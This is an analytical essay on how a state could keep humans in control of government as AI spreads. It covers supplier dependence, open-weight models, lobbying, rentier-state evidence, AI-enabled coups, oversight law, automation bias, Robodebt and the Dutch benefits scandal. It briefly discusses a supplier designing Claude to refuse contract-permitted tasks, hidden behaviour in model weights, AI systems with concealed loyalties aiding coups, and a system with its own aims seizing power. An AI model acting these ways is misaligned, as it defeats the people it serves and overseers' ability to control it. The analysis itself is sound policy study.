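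The judges also differed on how much a supplier can do to a model after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems, and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority in Washington thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. Both views can be right, because a supplier may be unable to access an installed copy but still decide how the next version will behave. A government that controls its own machines therefore still needs to test each new version.

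A holdout that bought from the same company would have far less influence over it than the Department of Defense, which is an enormous customer and had the law of the company's home country on its side. If a small foreign ministry of defence banned Claude, Anthropic would lose only one contract.

One of Anthropic's two remaining limits would also have kept people involved in decisions to kill. A holdout might welcome such a term because it would make those decisions harder for a future government to delegate. But depending on it would be unwise, since Anthropic had, by its own account, already given up its other restrictions in the negotiations, and a competitor could offer a contract with no restrictions.

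### Ways to reduce the dependence

A holdout could build its own model. Public institutions in Switzerland did so in 2025 with Apertus, whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. They trained it on a Swiss supercomputer, but the chips came from Nvidia, so a domestic model removes only some of the foreign suppliers. Keeping up with the best models would also cost far more than training a single model. Milward advised Britain to focus on using AI quickly instead of copying infrastructure and models. His company would profit from that advice, though it may be right for a country that mainly wants growth. A holdout that also wants independence has a reason to pay for some domestic capacity, even if it is worse than what foreign suppliers offer.

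Buying from several suppliers is a less expensive safeguard. The Department of Defense was able to remove Claude partly because it had contracts with other AI companies. But a foreign government with three American suppliers is protected only if one of them goes bankrupt, raises its prices or quarrels with it. The US government could order all three to stop supplying it on the same day. The foreign government would need suppliers that answer to different governments to guard against that, and the ministry would have to practise switching, perhaps by working on its second system for one week a year.

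*Open-weight models* are the most useful fallback at present. Their developers publish the *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable machines can run a copy. Edwards and Emberson, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in May 2026, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A ministry that lost its supplier could therefore switch to a model about as good as the best closed one from four months earlier. The lag would hardly matter for drafting letters or forecasting claims, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence.

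Nobody can withdraw weights that a government has already downloaded, and the government can choose when to update them. Farrell and Newman add that ordinary commodities with many sellers are unlikely to create this kind of network power. Open weights bring AI models closer to that condition because many companies can host the same model. But a developer could have trained hidden behaviour into the weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which some governments distrust and which could stop publishing their best work. If they did, a holdout's copy would keep running, but the gap would grow from four months to several years.

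The government also needs somewhere to run the model. If its AI normally uses 1,000 rented chips and the government owns 200, it can keep only a fifth of the work going after a cut-off. It would have to decide in advance which fifth, and would probably choose pensions and hospitals over restaurant inspections. It could also keep enough staff to do the most essential work without AI, though more slowly.

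In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open software from a company that belongs to the German state. The court still works with Microsoft, however. Its prosecutors also manage evidence with software from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. Replacing a word processor is fairly easy, but moving years of evidence could interrupt trials.

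Contracts can help a little. Milward said that Microsoft had committed to defending government customers in American courts and had built a new governance structure in the European Union to give customers there more scrutiny. A lawsuit might eventually restore a suspended service, but a ministry would need another way to pay pensions while it waited.

### The production web

Companies could weaken human government even if all of them were domestic. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, describes a scenario called the *production web*. In this scenario, companies adopt AI tools to assist their managers, then let the tools manage, because automated companies negotiate and deliver faster. Automated companies also find it easiest to deal with one another, so eventually mines, builders, power companies and robot factories trade mostly among themselves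 and need very little from companies that people still run.

In the scenario, people benefit from cheap goods and rising share prices for some time, but company boards gradually stop understanding what their companies do. The web of companies then uses up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people are certain of this, its facilities are too widespread and too closely tied to daily needs to shut down. Nobody planned the outcome, and no single company's decision caused it.

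This scenario could happen, but it comes with no estimate of its probability, and parts of it are open to doubt. Companies could keep operating while selling almost nothing to people. A steel company can sell to a robot factory, which sells to a mine, which sells to the steel company, for as long as the owners are happy to reinvest the profits. The owners could end this by demanding dividends or new directors. By then, though, they might be like a minister who has formal authority over her budget but nobody to calculate an alternative.

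The government would still have power over these companies, since they would need land, permits, electricity connections and courts to enforce their contracts. In a holdout, human officials and judges decide these matters. Waiting for their decisions could be the slowest step in an otherwise automated business, so the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for replacing them with AI.

Suppose that 20 companies together apply for 200,000 building permits a year, and that waiting for a human decision costs them €490 per permit. Human approval then costs them €98 million a year, or €4.9 million each, which is enough to justify a permanent lobbying office. Suppose also that human approval is worth €200 million a year to the country's 10 million citizens because it prevents dangerous buildings. The citizens together gain about twice as much as the companies lose, but each gains only €20,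 which is too little for most people to campaign over. The companies could therefore get human approval abolished even though the country would be worse off.

Companies' lobbyists could ask for automatic approval of small warehouses, then of larger ones, and describe each step as cutting red tape, without ever arguing against human government. They could also threaten to build abroad. Some of their requests would be reasonable, so a state that wanted to keep humans governing couldn't refuse them all. It could require each proposal to name the official who could still reverse a decision, and disclose companies' meetings with ministers so that opponents had time to respond.

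AI companies and their investors already lobby on the laws that govern AI. Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft had drafted an AI Bill for Britain, containing the regulation it considered sensible. In the United States, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers excessive regulation. Neither effort aims to remove human officials, but a ministry with few experts of its own may struggle to improve a supplier's draft, especially if it uses that supplier's AI to check the text.

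### Can a company operate without people in charge?

Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be a *natural person*, meaning a human being. A corporation there can't give an AI system a seat on its board, and shareholders always have somebody to sue. But directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers and outside experts, and a board that approved everything an AI system proposed would still satisfy the rule. A court might decide that the directors had neglected their duties, though usually only after something had gone wrong.

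The rule doesn't apply to limited liability companies, a more flexible form of business. Bayern (2015), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argues that American law already allows software to run one. A founder creates the company, signs an operating agreement that commits it to doing whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws. The company then has no members but can still own property, make contracts and go to court. Some laws dissolve a company that stays without members for too long. Bayern suggests that founders could avoid this, for example by setting up two companies that own each other.

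Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, disputes this reading and doubts that courts would accept a result that legislators never intended. Even if Bayern is right, such a company would need a bank, suppliers and a landlord willing to deal with it. A holdout could prevent such companies by requiring every company to name a living person who controls it and can stop its systems. It would have to apply the same rule to foreign companies operating on its territory, because founders would otherwise register elsewhere.

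Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personality to AI. These laws prevent a program from owning a factory or suing the government in its own name. They probably wouldn't stop Bayern's company, because the company is the legal person and the program only determines what the company does. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by also barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers, but human managers could still follow an AI system's advice every time.

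Kazakhstan has taken the opposite approach. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which holds the state's shares in oil, uranium and railway companies, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. This doesn't give SKAI control, because people can outvote it. On a board of eight people and one AI system, for example, the system's vote would decide the result only when the people split four to four. SKAI would have much more influence if the other members usually adopted its analysis, which they could do even if it had no vote.

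The appointment weakens accountability, since a court can't fine or imprison SKAI for a careless decision. The people who maintain SKAI could also change its vote, without having seats on the board themselves, by changing the data or instructions it uses.

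## What keeps a government dependent on its people?

Even if a holdout has reliable suppliers and safe borders, its ministers could stop serving most of the population. Citizens have votes, but governments also need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government agencies. A government that mistreats people badly enough runs short of money, soldiers or clerks. If machines can fill all these roles, citizens lose this protection, even if humans still hold every office.

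### What rulers need from people

The best-known version of this argument comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly. European rulers needed men and money for their wars, and the people who supplied them could ask for something in return, such as a parliament with a say over taxes. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that states that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to educate people and let them vote. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed after about two generations.

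Dependence also limits unelected rulers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and prepared to storm the Russian parliament. Commanders of the elite units they were counting on refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI would change the government's revenue by shrinking the wages it can tax. Irwin and colleagues reproduce an economic formula for the most that a government can collect by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

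(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of GDP when capital receives 40 per cent of income, but less than 10 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent. Governments in rich countries spend around 40 per cent of GDP, so most of their money would then have to come from something other than people's work.

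AI could also let a government police its people without needing many of them to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues expect surveillance systems to predict unrest and stop it early, and autonomous weapons wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd. In ordinary administration, people would lose the protection of officials who can apply a rule with some discretion, delay it or resign. If AI also wrote and interpreted the laws, they could become so complicated that citizens would need another AI system to find out their rights.

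These kinds of dependence could disappear at different times. A country might still have human police officers long after machines have taken over most paid work, and officers who refuse an order can protect people who no longer earn anything.

### Does oil money make governments less democratic?

The closest existing cases are *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. If the dependence argument is right, they should be less accountable to their citizens than other states are.

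Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. Each additional 10 per cent of GDP in oil exports was associated with a score about a third of a point lower. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points.

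Oil reduced democracy more in poor countries than in rich ones. In Ross's model, a new oil field that produces $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products didn't reduce democracy. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them instead of the government.

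Ross also found some support for taxation as a cause. States that raised more of their revenue through taxes tended to be more democratic, and including taxes in the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. His measure combines taxes on company profits with taxes on people, so it can't show what would happen if a government taxed AI companies instead of workers.

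Oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. One way to control for such differences is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made comparisons of this kind using data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to harm democracy. They also followed 53 states that relied on natural resources and concluded that at most eight had become less democratic because of those resources.

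Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that each side was partly right. Oil made little difference before the 1970s, when only a few countries produced much of it and foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and took the profits. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had counted oil states as unharmed if they became more democratic over time, without checking whether other states had done so faster.

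Later studies still disagree. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* reports that democracy scores rise about nine percentage points above their trend in the 15 years after a country's oil output peaks, mostly in countries that passed their peak after 1980. However, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of democracy and civil rights.

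The evidence moderately supports the claim that oil money has helped authoritarian governments stay in power since about 1980. The evidence that it destroys established democracies, which matters more to a democratic holdout, is much weaker. Norway had been a stable democracy with a competent, honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil, and it remains one. But it gets only about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil, so it still relies heavily on taxing its people. Venezuela had been a democracy since 1958, but it became authoritarian after 1999 while depending on oil revenue.

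Andersen and Ross's explanation suggests that a government's dependence on its people is affected by who receives the profits from AI. If the profits go to foreign companies, a holdout's government won't become a rentier, though it may become poor. If the government captures them, it needs taxpayers less.

### Did mass armies win people the vote?

Military technology has affected how many people a ruler needs. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives the example of bronze, which was so scarce that it could equip only a small elite of chariot warriors. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and massed infantry replaced the chariots. Power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

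In a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons later made mass armies less useful. The size of armies therefore changed with technology, as the dependence argument requires, but this doesn't establish whether large armies brought voting rights.

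Mass armies probably helped extend the vote in some countries. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and reformers campaigned under the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". In 1909, parliament agreed to give nearly all men the vote. Britain did the same in 1918, when it would have been hard to deny returning soldiers the vote on the grounds that they were too poor.

In other cases, military service and voting rights were not closely linked. Prussia conscripted men throughout the nineteenth century but gave the votes of the rich far more weight until 1918. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South couldn't vote until 1965. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Military service seems to have strengthened demands that people were already making, but governments could refuse them for a long time.

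For a state that wants to keep humans governing, the decline of mass armies is more informative than their rise. The United States ended the draft in 1973, France stopped conscripting men in 2001 and Germany did the same in 2011, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Rights can evidently outlast a need that helped create them, at least for fifty years and in countries that still need people's work and taxes.

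### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine predict that AI will remove the remaining needs too. *The Intelligence Curse* compares AI that can do most human work to oil, because it needs a lot of capital and a few companies and states will probably control it. Governments and companies that get their revenue from AI would gain nothing from investing in people, so they would stop. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for schools.

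They expect this curse to be stronger than the one oil brings. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, and have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and it wouldn't run out.

But oil states have differed greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to include Oman among the countries where most people live in abject poverty.

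Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine reply that this protection would fail if AI let the government spot every threat early, and that a ruler who buys off the public can return to repression later. Their argument is strong on this point, because a government with automated police would have much less to fear from a revolt.

The argument that governments look after citizens because they depend on people's work and taxes is less convincing for democracies. Retired people do little paid work and pay less tax than workers, yet rich countries spend an average of about 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions. Politicians fund these pensions largely because pensioners vote. If AI left everyone doing as little paid work as pensioners, a government that could lose an election would still have a strong reason to look after people.

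But votes protect people only while somebody enforces the result. A president who loses an election leaves office because officials, police and soldiers stop obeying him. Pensioners can rely on their votes partly because younger people hold those jobs. So whether the intelligence curse affects an established democracy depends more on who would carry out an illegal order than on who pays the taxes.

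One published response, *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, proposes citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. These would give people a say that doesn't depend on their wealth or work. But a government that could safely ignore an election could also ignore an assembly.

### The automation dilemma

A state that keeps humans in charge has to automate its economy to keep pace with a rival that delegates decisions to AI, but automation weakens its citizens' bargaining power with the government. If the state protects that power by keeping machines out of most jobs, it falls behind its rival.

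A strike puts less pressure on a government when people produce less of the country's output. Suppose people produce 60 per cent of output in an economy without much AI, and half of them stop work. Output falls by roughly 30 per cent, and the government has to negotiate. If people produce only 5 per cent of output, the same strike reduces output by only 2.5 per cent, and the government can wait. But at the growth rates in the earlier example, the automated economy would be about three times as large as the other one after 20 years. A citizen of the less automated state might reasonably accept having little leverage over the government in order to be rich and to live in a state that a rival can't easily push around.

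The dilemma is easier to manage if the holdout separates the work that makes it rich from the work that lets its government use force on its own people. Most rich countries have only about three police officers for every thousand residents. Keeping the police, prosecutors, prison staff and tax inspectors human would barely slow an automated economy's growth, and those are the people whose refusal to follow orders would matter most in a crisis.

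Armed forces are harder to keep human, because a state that faces automated weapons probably needs its own, and an automated army that can defend the border can also be used to occupy the capital. A state that keeps humans in government could require several people in different institutions to approve any use of such weapons at home, but only those few officials could then refuse, where thousands of soldiers could have refused before.

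### Ownership, taxes and early rights

Citizens who own part of the AI economy would have an income without working. Norway's fund, for example, is worth more than $300,000 per person, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. But ownership makes people richer without making the government need them. The main worry in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay Drago and Laine later adapted for their series, is that society will have less reason to care about people in general. According to a note in the essay, many readers mistook this for a worry about inequality.

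How people hold their share also matters. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. A candidate who promised to restore the full dividend won the next election. Voting therefore gave residents some protection that their nominal stake in the fund had not.

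Giving people shares of their own avoids that problem, but they may sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a few investors gained control of the most valuable firms. A holdout could ban people from selling their shares, but its people would then depend on the government to keep the ban and pay the income from the shares.

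Drago and Laine prefer to keep people economically useful by spreading AI tools that help individuals do more instead of replacing them. If this works, people keep their bargaining power as well as their income. But it requires a person with AI to remain more productive than AI alone, and the experiments on decision-making suggest that this often isn't so.

A token tax, the charge on AI services that Irwin and colleagues propose, would keep the government solvent when income from wages falls, but it could also turn the government into a rentier. Since the tax applies to final consumption, the government would collect more if citizens had more to spend, though this would give it little incentive to make them richer. If it gave a citizen €1,000 and she spent it all on AI services with a 10 per cent tax, the government would get back only €91.

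The tax would protect citizens better if a law committed the money to them in advance. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. This timing makes sense because people have the most bargaining power while the state still needs their work. A holdout could use that period to guarantee incomes, voting rights and access to the courts, and make these guarantees hard to repeal.

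Norway's experience supports securing rights first, as does research by Masi and Ricciuti cited in *The Intelligence Curse*. They found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine still doubt that good institutions could withstand such strong incentives on their own. Oil data can't settle this, because no democracy has yet been able to do without its people's work altogether. Early rights are probably the best of these options, since shares and tax payments also need courts and elections to protect them.

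### Would voters defend human government?

Voters can end human government in a democracy that has so far kept it. If they distrust their politicians and find AI helpful, a party could win an election by promising to let AI run the ministries.

Trust in government is low in some countries, but people who distrust politicians don't necessarily trust AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 17 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most or all of the time. In another Pew survey that year, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

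The answers are more favourable to AI when the question is about replacing politicians. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people in several countries whether they would give some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. About half of the Europeans said yes, as did about two-thirds of the Spanish respondents, but more than two-thirds of the British were against it. Respondents had not yet used today's AI, and they could compare politicians they knew with whatever algorithm they imagined.

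Voters have been less willing to choose such a machine in practice. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to vote in parliament as advised by an AI system that gathered local people's views. He received 179 votes. One eccentric candidate isn't much evidence, and a competent party with a record of good AI-run services might do far better. Support for human government would be most at risk if a neighbouring state that delegated decisions to AI had shorter hospital queues and lower taxes for several years.

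Officials seem likely to defend human government, because delegation threatens their jobs. Governments employ nearly a fifth of workers in rich countries, and these workers and their families are a large group of voters. Their unions can also stop public services, at least until machines can provide them. American dockworkers had similar power in 2024 because ports couldn't operate without them. They closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and their next contract limited automation.

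Public-sector unions mainly defend jobs and pay, so a government could promise every official a job until retirement and hand their decisions to AI. The officials would have little reason to strike, and the public might not notice. A state that relied on unions to keep humans governing would also need to give officials an interest in keeping their authority, for example by tying promotion to how well they question an AI system's advice.

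Political parties have mixed interests in keeping humans in charge. Politicians compete for office because it carries power, so a party gains little from winning ministries it can't direct. But a governing party may like to let an AI system cut benefits or close hospitals and then deny responsibility. Opposition parties have a clearer interest in keeping decisions reversible, since they hope to reverse some of them. Human government is therefore likely to have more reliable support where parties regularly lose power.

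### Ruling without human cooperation

A leader may also try to keep power for himself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI removes one of the main obstacles to seizing a state, the need for many people's help. They are especially concerned about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of to the law, systems with loyalties that their developers have hidden, and small groups that get sole access to the most capable systems.

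A coup is easier to hide when it needs fewer people. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. With 10 participants and a large number of loyal AI agents, it is about 90 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because people's decisions to talk aren't independent.

A leader already in office might be able to seize power gradually, without a sudden coup. He could replace retiring officials with AI systems, let those systems run the police, and then ignore an election he had lost. Every step but the last could look like a reasonable way to save money. This could happen in any state that automates its administration, including a holdout that has kept every important decision in human hands.

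The result could even count as human government. If one man understood the state's main decisions and could reverse them, the state would meet the definition of a holdout, because a human would be in effective control, even though everyone else would have no say. Citizens who want human government usually want to take part in it, or at least be able to remove whoever governs. For them, rule by a dictator with a loyal AI army would be little better than rule by the AI itself, and perhaps worse if the AI had been designed to serve the public.

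Such a ruler might not stay in control for long. A comment in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust AI systems to do it and can't easily use people to check them. This would make it much easier for a system with its own aims to take power.

He would also have too little time to govern. If he worked 16 hours every day and gave each decision 10 hours of thought, he could make 584 decisions a year. AI systems would make the rest, and he would have dismissed the officials who could have told him when those systems stopped doing what he wanted.

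## Which laws and institutions keep officials in real control?

Many legal systems already require a person to take part when a machine makes an important decision. A leader who wants to quietly replace officials with AI has to get around these rules and may face a lawsuit. But most of the rules cover individual cases, such as a loan or a benefits claim, and a person can take part in a decision without controlling it.

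### What do the laws require?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. A company or ministry may still make such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The last exception matters most for human government, because a cabinet with a parliamentary majority can pass such a law.

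A ministry can also avoid Article 22 by having an official click to confirm each result, since the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that a German agency's credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning might cover a welfare system whose recommendations officials almost always accept. But somebody has to bring the case, and the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) points out that people may not know a machine was involved.

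Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess claims for public benefits or asylum. Developers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. But the Act doesn't specify how many errors they have to catch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation.

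Before the EU's AI Act became law, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require tests of human oversight. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The person behind the wheel was allowed to brake, but the car gave an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to do so.

Europe has also postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect that July moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

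Both laws protect individuals, but neither covers the decisions that matter most to who governs a state. Dividing a benefits budget is not a decision about one person, and the AI Act exempts military systems, so a state could comply with both laws while AI wrote its budget and chose its military targets.

Some constitutions limit how far a state can delegate decisions to AI. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges. Parliament can delegate the power to make regulations only to the federal government, a minister or the state governments, and it must define the content, purpose and scope of that power. An AI system probably couldn't issue German regulations in its own name without a constitutional amendment. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that officials can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that changes its own rules without their control. The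 American limit is weaker. Congress can delegate its power if it gives the recipient an "intelligible principle" to follow, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one.

These rules determine who issues a decision, which is easier to check than who made it. A judge who signs a ruling written by an AI system would satisfy them, and so would a parliament that passes an AI-drafted bill overnight. Requiring a person to actually reach each decision can also hurt citizens. In 2018 an Australian court held that a computer-generated letter, which appeared to waive interest on a taxpayer's debt, was not a decision because no official had actually reached one. The taxpayer lost the case.

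### Why do human reviewers miss mistakes?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Under the last group, reviewers should generally be able to overrule the system, understand it and weigh other information. Green argues that people do none of these things reliably.

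Police in London had to check the matches suggested by a live facial recognition system, and they judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining a recommendation doesn't solve these problems, because explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more.

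*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine and stop checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A ministry could therefore make its own reviewers less likely to correct errors by giving them an "approve" button and a long form for objections.

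The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine tested online crowdworkers, who had little reason to care about the answer, on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, and all four studies that found no bias had tested experts in this way. Experienced officials may therefore review better than Green's evidence suggests.

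A large experiment with professionals is less encouraging. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. Some got advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed the advice as often as the first. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

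The participants weren't necessarily careless, since their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose performed, and the discriminatory system predicted performance more accurately (92 per cent against 85 in the lending task). In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Officials whose ministers want faster decisions would face a similar conflict.

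Training may help officials judge when to trust an algorithm. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify a military target. They then gave the cadets advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets were volunteers from one academy, and Kahn and colleagues can't prove that training made the difference.

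Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

Human review may get worse as AI gets better. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an AI system makes a serious mistake in one file out of 1,000, a reviewer who reads 30 files a day will encounter one about every 33 working days. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare. A more accurate system would leave fewer mistakes to catch, but those might be the hardest to see.

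Most of these studies also gave people one recommendation at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the standard models of oversight assume a system's output goes to a person. An agent that sends emails, updates records and moves money may have taken 40 steps before anyone sees a result, and a reviewer would have to work out which steps to question.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

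Officials have already lost control of much simpler systems. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the system assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work, and calculated a debt she didn't owe. Officials had previously used such mismatches as a reason to ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt they mostly stopped asking, so people had to find years-old payslips to prove the system wrong.

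Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled several times against debts calculated by averaging. The department didn't appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't use them.

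Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid then took cases to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that one of the debts was unlawful. It later settled a class action for about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts for more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims. Many had to repay a whole year's benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 the authority used a model to choose which claims to investigate, and having a nationality other than Dutch raised a claim's risk score. An official examined each claim the model selected but, according to an investigation by Amnesty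 International, received no explanation of the score, and so had little basis for disagreeing with it.

An internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly, but her superiors ignored her. The country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept reporting on the affair, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly demanded documents. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

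Both scandals were partly human failures. Ministers wanted to recover money, and the Dutch repayment rule came from people. But in both countries staff who saw the problem couldn't stop it, and control returned only when courts, journalists or parliaments intervened. That took more than three years in Australia and longer in the Netherlands. Outsiders would find a modern AI model much harder to challenge than Robodebt's averages, which anyone could show were wrong with a calculator.

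### What would officials need?

A ministry can't give reviewers much time for every file. In the example of the welfare ministry with 200,000 changes a month, 170,000 took effect without review. Officials could choose 1,000 of those at random each month and spend an hour on each, which would take about seven full-time staff. If 1 per cent of the changes were wrong, they would find about 10 mistakes. A jump to 30 the next month would show that something had gone wrong with the system. These reviews would protect the ministry's control of the programme, but most of the people with wrong awards would still have to appeal.

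The ministry can also make reviewers more alert. It could slip known mistakes into the files, as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. It could also make reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI system's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. But officials then do the whole task themselves and lose much of the time the system was meant to save, so this method suits a small number of important cases.

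People lose skills they don't use. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22 per cent of those done without the AI afterwards. The drop came within months, but the study wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused it.

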